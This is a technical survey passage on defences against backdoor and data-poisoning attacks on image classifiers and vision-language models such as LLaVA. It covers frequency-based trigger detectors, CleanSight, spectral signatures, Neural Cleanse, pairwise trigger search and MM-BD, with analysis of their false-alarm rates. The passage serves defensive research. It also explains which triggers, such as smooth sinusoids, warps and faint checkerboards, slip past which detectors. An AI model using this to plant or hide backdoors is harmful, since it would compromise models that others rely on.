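The blur in this test mixes 70% of a blurred image with 30% of the original, so even the finest detail keeps 30% of its strength. By calculation, a six-cycle wave would keep about half. Because the blur is this weak, the result does not contradict the *FreqDoor* experiments, where blurring nearly disabled LLaVA's backdoor.

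*ZIP*'s success against *WaNet* also needs qualification, because Zhang and colleagues used a 224×224 grid of control points instead of the original attack's 4×4. On the denser grid, neighbouring pixels move almost independently, which creates fine jitter that is easy to blur away. The cartoon, which has more of its energy in broad shapes, survived *ZIP* in most cases. *BadToken* (2025) likewise found that *ZIP* weakened a backdoor in LLaVA without removing it, especially when the trigger was a patch.

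Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders of these models should examine attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. In their backdoored models, a trigger drew attention away from the text prompt and towards the image. Their defence, *CleanSight*, compares an input's ratio of image attention to text attention with the ratios for 200 clean examples. If the input's ratio is abnormal, *CleanSight* suppresses the image tokens that receive the most attention. This reduced the ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B to between 0% and 4.74% across six attacks and four datasets.

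*CleanSight* needs access to the model's internal computations, so a customer of a hosted service cannot run it. Blended triggers required a stricter threshold than patches because they spread attention over more tokens. A smooth trigger would probably do the same, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

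## Looking for triggers in the frequency spectrum

Filtering alters every picture, including clean ones. A defender can instead compute each picture's spectrum and reject only the pictures whose spectra look unusual. This takes little computation. *BeniFul* (2024) lists one model query per input for a frequency detector and 100 for *STRIP*. The approach works only if a trigger's spectrum differs from that of an ordinary photograph, which is doubtful for a smooth trigger.

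### Why sharp triggers leave excess fine detail

Sharp edges and noise add fine detail, which stands out because photographs contain so little of it.

Pixel noise is the simplest case because it has the same power at every frequency. Suppose a 32×32 photograph has a standard deviation of 50 levels and its power falls as 1/*f*². Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels would raise the power by less than 0.1% at one cycle per image and by about 16% at 14 cycles.

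A uniform 4×4 patch 128 levels brighter than its surroundings would add about 7% to the photograph's energy at eight cycles and above, roughly half as much as the noise adds. A patch with multicoloured detail adds more. A blended picture contributes its own outlines, so a cartoon leaves a clearer trace than a soft landscape would. Zeng and colleagues also examined triggers made by image generators, such as an artificial smile, and attributed their high frequencies to the upsampling steps that generators use to enlarge an image.

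### A classifier trained on altered photographs

A defender rarely has examples of the attacker's trigger. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to separate clean photographs from photographs that they had altered themselves, in five ways:

- a white rectangle of random size and position
- a rectangle of random colour
- Gaussian noise
- a shadow of random shape
- a faint blend with another photograph from the dataset

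The classifier received the cosine transform of the whole image instead of its pixels. For 32-pixel images, it was a small network with six convolutional layers. For 224-pixel photographs of public figures, a single weighted sum of the coefficients was enough. This simple version worked well once images were wider than about 160 pixels, probably because larger images have more high-frequency coefficients.

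They then tested the classifier on triggers that were not in its training data. The average detection rate was 98.5% over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. The same approach applied to raw pixels averaged 45.7%. Even that figure overstates the pixel version's performance, because on face images it caught 79% of the triggered images but also flagged about two thirds of the clean ones.

Zeng and colleagues compared eight architectures on CIFAR-10 and chose the one that detected all the test triggers well, which complicates the claim that the detector needs no knowledge of the attack. For networks with three, four, five and six convolutional layers and the same maximum width, the detection rates for a plain *BadNets* square were 75%, 78%, 77% and 90.5%. For a trigger that changes only a few pixels, they were 98%, 93%, 83% and 100%. All four networks had between 98.4% and 98.6% accuracy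 on the training alterations, so a defender without the attacker's triggers would have had little basis for choosing the best one.

### The false alarms behind the headline

The detection rate covers only triggered images. Half of each test set was clean, so the false-alarm rate *F* follows from the detection rate *D* and the overall accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{D+(1-F)}{2}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad F=1+D-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

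On German traffic signs, the detector caught 100% of images with one of the triggers, but its accuracy was 93.96%, so it must have flagged about 12% of the clean signs.

The next table gives the implied false-alarm rates and the share of alarms that would be correct if one image in 1,000 were poisoned. "Tuned" means the researchers adjusted the detector using 100 clean images from the new dataset and altered copies of them.

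| Training data → test data | Triggered images caught (average) | Clean images flagged | Correct alarms at one poisoned image in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces → faces | 99.5% | 1.4% | 1 in 15 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 2.3% | 1 in 24 |
| German signs → German signs | 98.1% | 12% | 1 in 124 |
| CIFAR-10 → German signs | 99.2% | 63% | 1 in 640 |
| CIFAR-10 → German signs, tuned | 91.2% | 17% | 1 in 190 |
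| CIFAR-10 → Chinese signs | 95.7% | 76% | 1 in 790 |
| CIFAR-10 → Chinese signs, tuned | 92.9% | 25% | 1 in 270 |

In a set of one million traffic sign images, 1,000 of them poisoned, the detector trained on German signs would flag about 120,000 clean images. A team training its own model might discard everything flagged and accept losing about an eighth of its data, but a live service could hardly reject one in eight of its customers' pictures.

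The detector gave many more false alarms on a new dataset, and tuning only partly corrected this. Tuning also cut the detection rate for the blended cartoon on German signs from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a defender can train the detector on large public datasets and then transfer it. The high detection rates support this, but a detector that flags most clean images would have high detection rates anyway.

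The entry for the generated smile needs checking. Its published figures imply that the detector flagged 12% of clean faces, compared with 1.4% for the other five face triggers. The false-alarm rate depends only on the clean images, so it should not change with the trigger. The two published figures also exactly match an entry for traffic signs, which suggests a copying error.

### Tests by other researchers

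*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) ran this detector on backdoored CIFAR-10 models and rejected every image it flagged. On a model without a backdoor, clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, counting rejected images as errors. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Trigger | ASR without a defence | ASR with the detector | Successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
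| *BadNets* patch | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 91.9% | 10.8% | 88% |
| Sinusoid | 82.7% | 43.5% | 47% |
| *WaNet* | 93.7% | 86.5% | 8% |

The detector stopped about half of the successful sinusoid attacks, far more than its false-alarm rate would produce by chance. It almost completely missed *WaNet*, even though that attack mainly changes fine detail. *WaNet* warps the image, and moving an edge by half a pixel shifts its component waves but hardly changes their strength, so the spectrum keeps its usual shape.

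Xie and colleagues also report an AUROC of only 75.1% for the patch that the detector stopped every time. The test set probably explains the contradiction. For the AUROC, they added slightly noisy copies of the clean and triggered images, following the procedure in *SCALE-UP* (2023). The detector had learned to treat noise as a sign of tampering. If it cannot tell a noisy clean image from a triggered one, half of the comparisons become coin tosses, and the AUROC is

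$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$$

The AUROC is within 0.2 percentage points of this value for seven of the 12 attacks tested. A defender should therefore expect false alarms on grainy photographs, such as those taken in poor light.

*SCALE-UP* reports that the detector has an AUROC of 0.891 for the patch on CIFAR-10 and 0.461 for *WaNet*, which is slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because interpolation during warping removes a little fine detail. Results conflict for the image-specific trigger SSBA. Xie and colleagues' version of the detector reduced the trigger's ASR to zero, while *SCALE-UP* reports an AUROC of 0.497. *SCALE-UP* did not test the detector on a sinusoid or an optimised smooth trigger.

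### Retraining the detector on smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues designed their optimised smooth trigger to leave no high-frequency trace. On traffic signs, their original detector still caught 55.31% of images containing the trigger and reduced the attack's ASR from 97.86% to 40.97%. If the test set was again half clean, the reported F1 score of 0.664, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, implies that the detector also flagged about 11% of clean signs. The smooth trigger was therefore much harder to detect than the earlier ones.

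The researchers then retrained the detector on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The first used images with a single blurred pattern. The retrained detector recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other blurred patterns and on the optimised trigger.

The second used 20,000 images, half of them with the optimised trigger. After one pass through them, the detector had an accuracy of 82.49% on that trigger and caught an average of 89.37% of images with unseen blurred patterns. Zeng and colleagues explain the difference by the distances inside the detector, where images with the optimised trigger lay closest to the clean ones. A boundary that separated those two groups therefore also put the other blurred patterns on the suspicious side.

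A boundary so close to the clean images should also produce more false alarms. The retrained detector reduced the optimised trigger's ASR from 97.25% to 19.72%, which implies it caught about 80% of triggered images, assuming the images it missed were typical. On a half-clean test set, an accuracy of 82.49% would then mean it flagged roughly 15% of clean images, compared with 2.3% before retraining. On traffic signs, the implied false-alarm rate rose only from about 11% to 13%, while detection rose from 55.31% to 85.53%.

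Also using the detector to clean the training set reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 only slightly further, to 18.03%. When 10% of the training images are poisoned, a detector that misses a fifth of them leaves about 2% of the training set poisoned, which was evidently enough for the model to learn the trigger.

These results show that a defender can prepare for smooth triggers by making some and retraining on them. But each test used the same optimised trigger as the retraining. A stricter test would use a trigger that someone else optimised on a different network, and would also include sinusoids and combinations of a few faint waves.

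### What a collection can reveal

A low-frequency trigger may be too faint to identify in one photograph but easy to find by averaging a thousand. If the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, averaging preserves it, while the photographs' own low-frequency patterns largely cancel because they vary in strength and position.

Suppose a share *p* of *n* images contains a wave of amplitude *A* in a fixed position. The wave shifts the average coefficient at its frequency by *pA*. If the natural strength of that wave has a standard deviation of σ between images, the average varies by only σ/√*n*. The shift, measured in standard deviations of the average, is

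$$z=\frac{pA}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{A}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *m* = *pn* is the number of poisoned images. The ratio *A*/σ measures how much the wave stands out in one image, so averaging helps only when *m* exceeds √*n*. In a class of 5,000 images, that means at least 71 poisoned ones.

If 32×32 greyscale photographs have a standard deviation of 50 levels and follow the 1/*f*² law, a horizontal wave of *f* cycles has a natural standard deviation of about 15.5/*f* levels. The table gives the values of *z* calculated under these assumptions for a trigger wave of amplitude 8.

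| Cycles | In one image | Average of 5,000 images, 50 poisoned | Average of 5,000 images, 500 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 14 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 51 |

A defender who checks about 1,000 coefficients in each of ten classes needs a threshold of about five standard deviations to keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%. At that threshold, the two-cycle wave is undetectable in a single image but becomes detectable once about 340 of the 5,000 images contain it. The defender should average each class separately, because both clean-label and mislabelled attacks concentrate the poisoned images in the target class. Incoming images can be grouped by their predicted label.

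Under the same assumptions, the sinusoid of Barni and colleagues, with six cycles and an amplitude of 20, would stand out by nearly eight standard deviations in a single image. This may help explain why a detector built for fine detail detected about half of the sinusoids. LFBA's fainter trigger is a better candidate for averaging across images. If its typical change of 1.6 levels comes from three equal waves, each has an amplitude of about 1.3. A six-cycle wave of that amplitude would stand out by only half a standard deviation in one image. If 5% of the training data were poisoned and relabelled, about a third of the target class would contain the wave, and the class average would shift by about 15 standard deviations.

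These are predictions from a simple model of photographs, and real collections can violate its assumptions in several ways:

- **Few poisoned images.** Twenty images in a class of 5,000 give *m*/√*n* = 0.28, so averaging makes the pattern harder to detect than it is in one image.
- **Patterns that vary between images.** The shifts cancel if the wave appears in different positions. The same applies to warps, which have no fixed pattern.
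- **Shared layouts.** Aligned faces all have eyes and a mouth in the same places, and landscapes tend to be bright at the top. Their averages contain strong low-frequency patterns without any trigger.

The defender can account for shared layouts by comparing the suspect class with clean images of the same kind, but a small reference set adds its own variation. With 100 clean images for comparison, the two-cycle wave in the last column of the table would fall from 7.3 standard deviations to about one. A sinusoid should be easier to identify this way than a broad optimised pattern, because an isolated spike at one frequency looks less like a layout.

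For patterns that change position, the defender can average the power of each wave instead of its signed coefficient, because power does not depend on position. Averaging power is less sensitive to faint triggers, and the trigger in the two-cycle example would stand out by about 3.8 standard deviations instead of 7.3. The method could help against *FreqDoor*, which changes the pixels of each image differently but moves the amplitudes of all the images towards those of the same source picture.

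A plot of the average spectrum cannot replace this calculation. Zeng and colleagues plotted the average spectrum of 10,000 images that all contained their smooth trigger and found it similar to that of natural images. But such a plot covers a very wide range of values, so a statistically clear shift in a few strong coefficients may not show.

*LADDER* (2024) mainly describes an attack but also proposes a related detector. The detector groups cosine coefficients by their distance from the lowest frequency and computes an anomaly score from the average magnitude in each group. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the score was lower for clean data than for data poisoned by any of the black-box attacks compared. This difference in averages could help screen a whole dataset, but it does not give the false-alarm rate for individual images.

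The one-pixel checkerboard of Yang and colleagues is easy to learn because it is separable, which should also make it easy to detect. Under the assumptions above, the pattern at an amplitude of 10 would stand out by about 20 standard deviations in a single image. Yang and colleagues' targeted filter already computes the necessary coefficient, so it could flag images as well as subtract the pattern. Photographs with mesh or printed halftones could also have high coefficients, so a defender would have to measure the false alarm rate.

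### *FREAK* and the frequencies a model responds to

A photograph's spectrum shows what is in the picture, but not which parts affect the model. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, built a detector, FREAK, that looks at the model's response:

1. Compute how sensitive the model's top score is to the magnitude of each frequency in the image.
2. Mark the 5,000 most sensitive frequencies and count how they are distributed across the spectrum.
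3. Measure the distance between this distribution and the average for 32 clean images.
4. Flag the image if the distance is unusual compared with those of another 128 clean images.

The method's first step requires the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted service cannot run it. Hammoud and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18. An earlier attack, CYO, hides its trigger at the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive.

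| Trigger | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.39% |
| CYO | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| *BadNets* patch | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| FIBA (low frequencies) | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| Sinusoid | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blended picture | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| *WaNet* | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FIBA is the clearest test on a low-frequency trigger. Hammoud and colleagues attribute its lower detection rate to clean images also making a network attend to low frequencies, so the trigger changes the distribution less. The difference grew when they made the detector stricter. At a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%, it still caught every FTrojan image but only 65% of FIBA images. If one image in 1,000 carried the FIBA trigger, about one alarm in 20 would be correct. The FIBA trigger in this test was strong, with a PSNR of 24.0 dB, or a typical change of 16 levels, so a fainter version might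 be harder to detect.

The researchers suggest that FREAK caught the sinusoid because of its high frequency, but they do not state the frequency. If they used the published six cycles, the frequency was low for ImageNet-sized photographs, and FREAK more likely caught it because the trigger concentrates the model's response at one point in the spectrum. High frequency does not guarantee detection either, since FREAK caught only about half of the one-pixel checkerboards in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

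In an appendix, Hammoud and colleagues also test a repair method, which deletes the most sensitive frequencies and has a neural network fill them in. On CIFAR-10, replacing a quarter of the frequencies reduced FIBA's ASR from 96.54% to 14.55% and clean accuracy from 92.51% to 90.02%. The method worked much less well on ImageNet. Their comparison with blurring and compression is weak evidence because almost all the success rates listed for those filters are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test used only 14 images.

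### Frequency analysis of model updates

Several recent defences look for frequency patterns in model updates or gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights change, rather than in images. *ZORRO* (2025) and *TASER* (2026) apply the cosine transform to these numbers to protect systems in which several participants train a model together. A low frequency in an update or gradient means that neighbouring entries have similar values. This has no direct connection to slow changes in brightness across an image, so success with these methods does not show that they can find smooth triggers in images.

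*ProtegoFed* (2026) applies frequency analysis to the gradients of individual text examples. It also cites experiments in which backdoors had a "low-frequency" tendency and models learned them faster than normal behaviour. In those experiments, frequency means how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. A backdoor that maps many different inputs to one output is low-frequency in this sense, even if its trigger is a one-pixel checkerboard.

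### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, a method published in 2018, looks for outliers among a network's features, not in the image's spectrum. For each class, the defender subtracts the average feature vector, finds the direction *v* in which the remaining vectors vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance along that direction:

$$s_i=\big(v^{\top}(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the feature vector of image *i*, and the bar marks the class average. *v* is the top singular vector of the centred features, which is why the method is called "spectral". The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

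The method works if the poisoned images cause the largest variation in their class. Shifting the features of a share *p* of the class by a distance Δ adds *p*(1 − *p*)Δ² to the variance in that direction. With 20 poisoned images among 5,000, Δ would have to be about 16 times the natural standard deviation just to add as much variance as the class already has in that direction.

In Yang and colleagues' test with those numbers, spectral signatures detected none of the checkerboard images and flagged 15% of the clean ones. On the ImageNet subset, where 40% of the target class was poisoned, the method again detected none and flagged 19% of the clean images. The small number of poisoned images could explain the first failure but not the second. Yang and colleagues attribute both to the weak trigger, which left the poisoned features mixed with the clean ones.

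A trigger that a frequency detector misses may still stand out in the model's features. Xie and colleagues also tested activation clustering, which groups feature vectors to find poisoned images. It reduced the sinusoid's ASR from 82.7% to 14.2%, compared with 43.5% for the frequency detector, without lowering clean accuracy. But its AUROC on the noisy test set was only 53.6%, so the result may not hold for imperfect photographs.

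Their own detector briefly trains a copy of the suspect model on deliberately mislabelled clean images. The copy loses its ability to recognise the normal classes but keeps the backdoor, so if it agrees with the original model on an input, that suggests the input contains a trigger. Using this copy together with a second one trained on correct labels reduced the sinusoid's ASR to 1.6%, with an AUROC of 99.8%. The method makes no assumption about the trigger's frequency, but it requires the model's weights and, in the main tests, 2,000 clean images.

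*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces that ten attacks left in the image, the features and the weights. Triggers that barely changed the image often left clear traces inside the model, and every family of attacks was conspicuous in at least one of the three places. None of the ten attacks used a sinusoid or an optimised smooth pattern. The researchers also warn that an attack can appear well hidden because the model never learned it. A detector's failure on a smooth trigger is therefore informative only if the trigger had a high attack success rate on the same model.

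## Reconstructing a trigger from a trained model

A defender who has a model's weights but no poisoned images can search for the trigger itself. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A backdoor gives the target class an unusually cheap entrance. One small change moves images from the other classes into it.
2. A numerical search can find this change, or one that works equally well, from the weights and a few clean images.
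3. In a model without a backdoor, every class requires a much larger change, so an exceptionally small one marks its class as an outlier.

Any of these reconstruction methods can fail. The attacker may have poisoned images from only one class, in which case no small change moves images from the other classes into the target class. The search may also assume the wrong kind of change. In some clean models, a small change is enough to move images into a particular class, so a method can flag a model that has no backdoor.

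### The mask in *Neural Cleanse*

In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse*, the method that most later work builds on or competes with. It assumes that the trigger covers part of the image. A mask *m*, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, sets how much of the image a pattern *p* replaces:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

For each class *t*, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

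$$\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),t\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

where *L* is the classification loss and *k* runs over the pixels. The loss falls as more images move into class *t*, while the sum over the mask penalises every pixel that the pattern covers. The constant λ balances the two.

A model with ten classes yields ten mask sizes *S*. The outlier test measures how far each lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

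$$a_t=\frac{|S_t-\text{median}(S)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 counts as a backdoor target. Suppose nine classes have masks of 70, 75, 80 and so on up to 110 pixels, and the tenth has a mask of 12. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the tenth class has an index of 4.1 and no other class exceeds 1.3.

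### What an image-wide pattern costs the mask

A pattern that covers the whole image needs a mask that does too, which contradicts the assumption that the mask is small. But the mask can be faint, and the penalty depends on its opacity as well as its area. The next table gives the estimated total mask needed to imitate four triggers on a 32×32 image. The estimates assume a mid-grey image, where a mask value of *m* can change a pixel by at most 127.5*m* levels.

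| Trigger | Total mask, in fully covered pixels |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard that raises every other pixel by 1.3 levels | 5 |
| Opaque 4×4 patch | 16 |
| Sinusoid of amplitude 20 | 102 |
| Picture blended at 10% opacity | 102 |

The very faint checkerboard has a smaller mask norm than the patch, so *Neural Cleanse* could detect it. The sinusoid's mask norm equals that of an opaque patch covering a tenth of the image. In the invented example, the sinusoid's target class would look like an ordinary class, unless the model also responded to a much weaker version of the sinusoid.

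### One search for each pair of classes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, dropped the mask. Their search looks for the smallest pattern *v* that, when added to images of one class *s*, moves most of them to another class *t*:

$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{class }s}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x+v)=t\big]\ge\pi$$

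The norm ‖*v*‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 when the model chooses class *t* and 0 otherwise, *n*ₛ is the number of images, and π is 0.8 in the main tests. The search starts from a blank pattern, takes small steps that raise the average probability of class *t*, and stops as soon as the model assigns 80% of the images to that class. Stopping early keeps the pattern small, so the algorithm needs no explicit penalty.

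Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs. For each pair, the outlier test uses the reciprocal *r* = 1/‖*v*‖₂, which is large when the pattern is small. If the model has only one target class, at most nine pairs can involve it. The researchers therefore set aside the nine largest reciprocals and fit a gamma distribution to the other 81, allowing for the cut-off. With *G* as the fitted cumulative distribution, the chance that the largest of 90 ordinary values would be at least as large as the observed one is

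$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{90}$$

They report a backdoor if *p* is below 0.05. When they fitted the distribution to all 90 values instead of setting the largest aside, detection of checkerboard backdoors fell from 92% to 44% in one setting and from 100% to 52% in another, because the distribution meant to represent normal values then included the backdoor's own.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and a one-pixel checkerboard that brightened every other pixel by about 1.3 levels out of 255. The attacker drew the poisoned images from one source class or from all nine, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was at least 97%. Each column of the table covers 25 models.

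| Method | Detected, one source class | Detected, nine source classes | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise search | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| *Neural Cleanse* with a squared mask penalty | 64% | 100% | 28% |

The pairwise search counted as successful only if it identified both the source class and the target class. In the single-source models that it missed, it identified the right target but the wrong source, because the backdoor had spread to classes that the attacker never poisoned. *Neural Cleanse* requires one pattern to move images from all nine classes to the target, which explains why it failed when a small change could move images from only one of them. With nine source classes, it detected every checkerboard, as would be expected from the small mask that a checkerboard needs.

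The search needs few clean images. On four-pixel triggers, ten per class were enough to detect more than 80% of the backdoors.

### How closely the recovered pattern matches

A reconstruction can reveal a backdoor without reproducing the trigger. When Xiang and colleagues planted a checkerboard with a norm of 1.2, the search found the backdoor in all 25 models and returned checkerboards with an average norm of 0.10, the faintest version that still worked. For ordinary class pairs in the same models, the perturbations it found had an average norm of 1.24. The planted trigger was about as large as these natural perturbations, so the detector succeeded only because the models also responded to a much weaker checkerboard.

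A search that only has to move images can also return a fragment. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, report that it would recover several patches of a checkerboard instead of the whole pattern. Their version is for a team that has the suspect training set. It asks for a pattern that moves images into class *t* when added and moves poisoned images out of it when subtracted:

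$$\max_v\ \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{class }t}\log\big(1-p_t(x-v)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{n_s}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{class }s}\log p_t(x+v)$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to class *t*. A fragment of the trigger usually scores badly on the subtraction because the rest of the trigger remains in the poisoned images, so the model still classifies them as *t*.

Two of the six triggers in the tests covered the whole image. One was a checkerboard that raised every other pixel by 2 levels, and the other raised one pixel in four by 3 levels. Each was tested with one, three and nine source classes on two network designs, making 12 attacks. The method detected all 12 and identified the correct target class each time. It also detected every attack that used the other four triggers, and wrongly flagged one of 12 clean training sets.

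The researchers describe the recovered checkerboard as accurate, with a squared error of 2×10⁻⁵ per pixel. For comparison, a uniform brightening of one level would have an error of about 1.5×10⁻⁵ in each colour channel, or 4.6×10⁻⁵ summed over three channels. If the published error is an average over channels, the uniform change would match the true checkerboard better than the reconstruction does. If it is a sum, the reconstruction has less than half the error of the uniform change.

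The recovered patterns were good enough to clean the data. For the checkerboard with one source class, subtracting the reconstruction flagged 94.8% of the poisoned images on the wider network, but also 8.4% of the target class's clean images. On the narrower network, it flagged 93.6% of the poisoned images and 20.9% of the clean ones. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the models, no attack had a success rate above 4.9%.

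### Whether a smooth trigger is small enough to stand out

None of these triggers was smooth. Slow waves generally need a larger amplitude than a one-pixel checkerboard, and the resulting larger norm makes them less anomalous in a search that ranks patterns by norm. The table compares the norms of several triggers on a 32×32 colour image. All the norms except those for the ordinary class pairs are calculated from published amplitudes or PSNRs.

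| Pattern | Norm |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard that raises every other pixel by 1.3 levels | 0.20 |
| Checkerboard that raises every other pixel by 2 levels | 0.31 |
| LFBA, three optimised slow waves | 0.34 |
| FTrojan, middle and high frequencies | 0.50 |
| Smallest perturbation found for ordinary class pairs (average) | 1.24 |
| Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, amplitude 10 | 2.2 |
| Six-cycle sinusoid, amplitude 20 | 3.1 |

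LFBA's trigger is well below the level of ordinary pairs, so a pairwise search should be able to detect it. The sinusoid is far above that level and would stand out only if the model responded to it at less than about 40% of full strength. Barni and colleagues' traffic-sign networks often failed to respond even at full strength, though a network trained on thousands of relabelled examples might respond to a fainter wave. Yang and colleagues' 2026 checkerboard attack is also above the level of ordinary pairs, which may partly explain why it evaded several reconstruction methods.

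These comparisons are rough because the 1.24 comes from one network design on CIFAR-10, but they suggest that a more visible trigger can be harder to reconstruct. A plain sinusoid is easier for a person to notice than LFBA but harder to identify by its norm.

A defender could improve the odds of finding a smooth trigger by restricting the search to low frequencies. In a 32-pixel image, the lowest 16×16 cosine coefficients in each colour channel cover waves of up to 7.5 cycles, which reduces the search from 3,072 unknowns to 768. A smooth trigger lies almost entirely within this range, so the search could still find it at nearly its original norm. The smallest perturbation for an ordinary pair cannot shrink when options are removed, and the gap between the planted trigger and natural perturbations should therefore widen. Because the restricted search would miss any trigger made of fine detail,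 a defender would also need to run the unrestricted search and allow for the additional chance of a false alarm.

### Two classes, or several triggers

Outlier tests need enough ordinary classes for comparison. A medical classifier that chooses between "disease" and "no disease" has only two classes. If an attacker plants several triggers with different targets, the resulting outliers also distort the comparison.

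*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) compares images instead of classes. The method finds a small perturbation that changes the model's prediction for one image, then checks how many other images of the same class it also changes. It repeats the search from random starting points and averages the result over all images to get the expected transferability (ET), which estimates the probability that a perturbation made for one image also works on another.

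The threshold is always one half. Take two random images of the same class. Let *P*both be the probability that each image's perturbation works on the other, and *P*neither the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, it works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. Therefore

$$ET=P_{\text{both}}+\frac{1-P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}}{2}=\frac12+\frac{P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}}{2}$$

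In a clean model, a perturbation fitted closely to one image usually fails on another, so *P*neither is large and ET stays below one half. In a backdoored model, the trigger is a small perturbation that works on nearly every image, which raises ET above one half.

The researchers built 145 two-class tasks from six image datasets. Their search for added patterns found every target class in 136 of 145 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 145 clean ones. A version that searched for patches succeeded on 103 of 105 backdoored models but flagged 14 clean ones. The added patterns included a checkerboard of 3 levels, but the researchers chose patterns at random and combined the results, so the detection rate for the checkerboard alone is unknown.

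They also trained models with one, two or three backdoors on the full versions of three datasets. The highest ET in each of these nine models was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 for the three clean models. These results support the threshold, but one model for each combination gives little idea of how often the threshold would fail.

### Looking for an abnormal margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, do not try to model the trigger at all. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, *g*. The method searches for any input, however meaningless to a person, on which one class beats the rest by as much as possible:

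$$M_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

For each class, the search starts from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin it finds. The method then fits a gamma distribution to all the margins except the largest and uses it to test whether the largest is abnormal. It requires no clean images and took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 seconds for *Neural Cleanse*.

A backdoor should inflate the target's margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, whereas the natural features of birds or trucks vary widely. Training can therefore attach a very strong response to the trigger. A linear model, in which each score is a weighted sum *w*·*x* of the pixels, makes the argument precise. Suppose training gives every image a margin of at least τ. For a source image *x* and its triggered copy *x* + *v*,

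$$w_s\cdot x-w_t\cdot x\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_t\cdot(x+v)-w_s\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau$$

Adding the inequalities gives (*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)·*v* ≥ 2τ. The trigger alone therefore raises the target's score relative to the source's by at least twice the margin guaranteed for real images. Deep networks are not linear, so their behaviour has to be tested.

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with earlier methods on one-pixel checkerboards. Each percentage is based on 30 models. The traffic-sign attacks used every class except the target as a source.

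| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | Clean traffic-sign models flagged | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 43% | 67% | 100% | 33% | 90% |
| Pairwise search | 23% | 100% | 97% | 33% | 100% |
| MM-BD | 13% | 87% | 90% | 10% | 73% |

The pairwise search detected the most checkerboards, but it also raised many more false alarms than in its designers' own tests. On traffic signs, the researchers reduced the computation by running only one search per target class, so that result does not reflect the full method. MM-BD missed more checkerboards but was much less likely to flag a clean model. It also worked on a wider range of triggers, detecting at least 77% of each of the others in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, while the pairwise search detected only 13% to 23% of opaque patches.

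MM-BD also detected all ten models backdoored with *WaNet*, whose trigger cannot be described as a fixed added pattern. Weakly learned backdoors were harder to find. In a clean-label attack, MM-BD detected all ten models when the ASR was 94%, but only six of ten when it was 65%. None of the five triggers in the main tests was smooth. The reasoning behind MM-BD does not depend on the trigger's frequency, but a weakly learned sinusoid may not inflate the margin enough to be detected.

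### Why capping neurons fails on a checkerboard

The companion repair method caps every neuron's output without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues set the caps as low as they can while keeping the model's scores on clean images almost unchanged. A trigger that works by driving a few neurons to extreme values then loses its effect.

With 20 clean images per class, the repair reduced the average attack success rate to between 1.8% and 12.2% for patches, blended patterns and one-pixel changes. For checkerboards, the rate remained above 99%, and it was still above 50% with 500 images per class.

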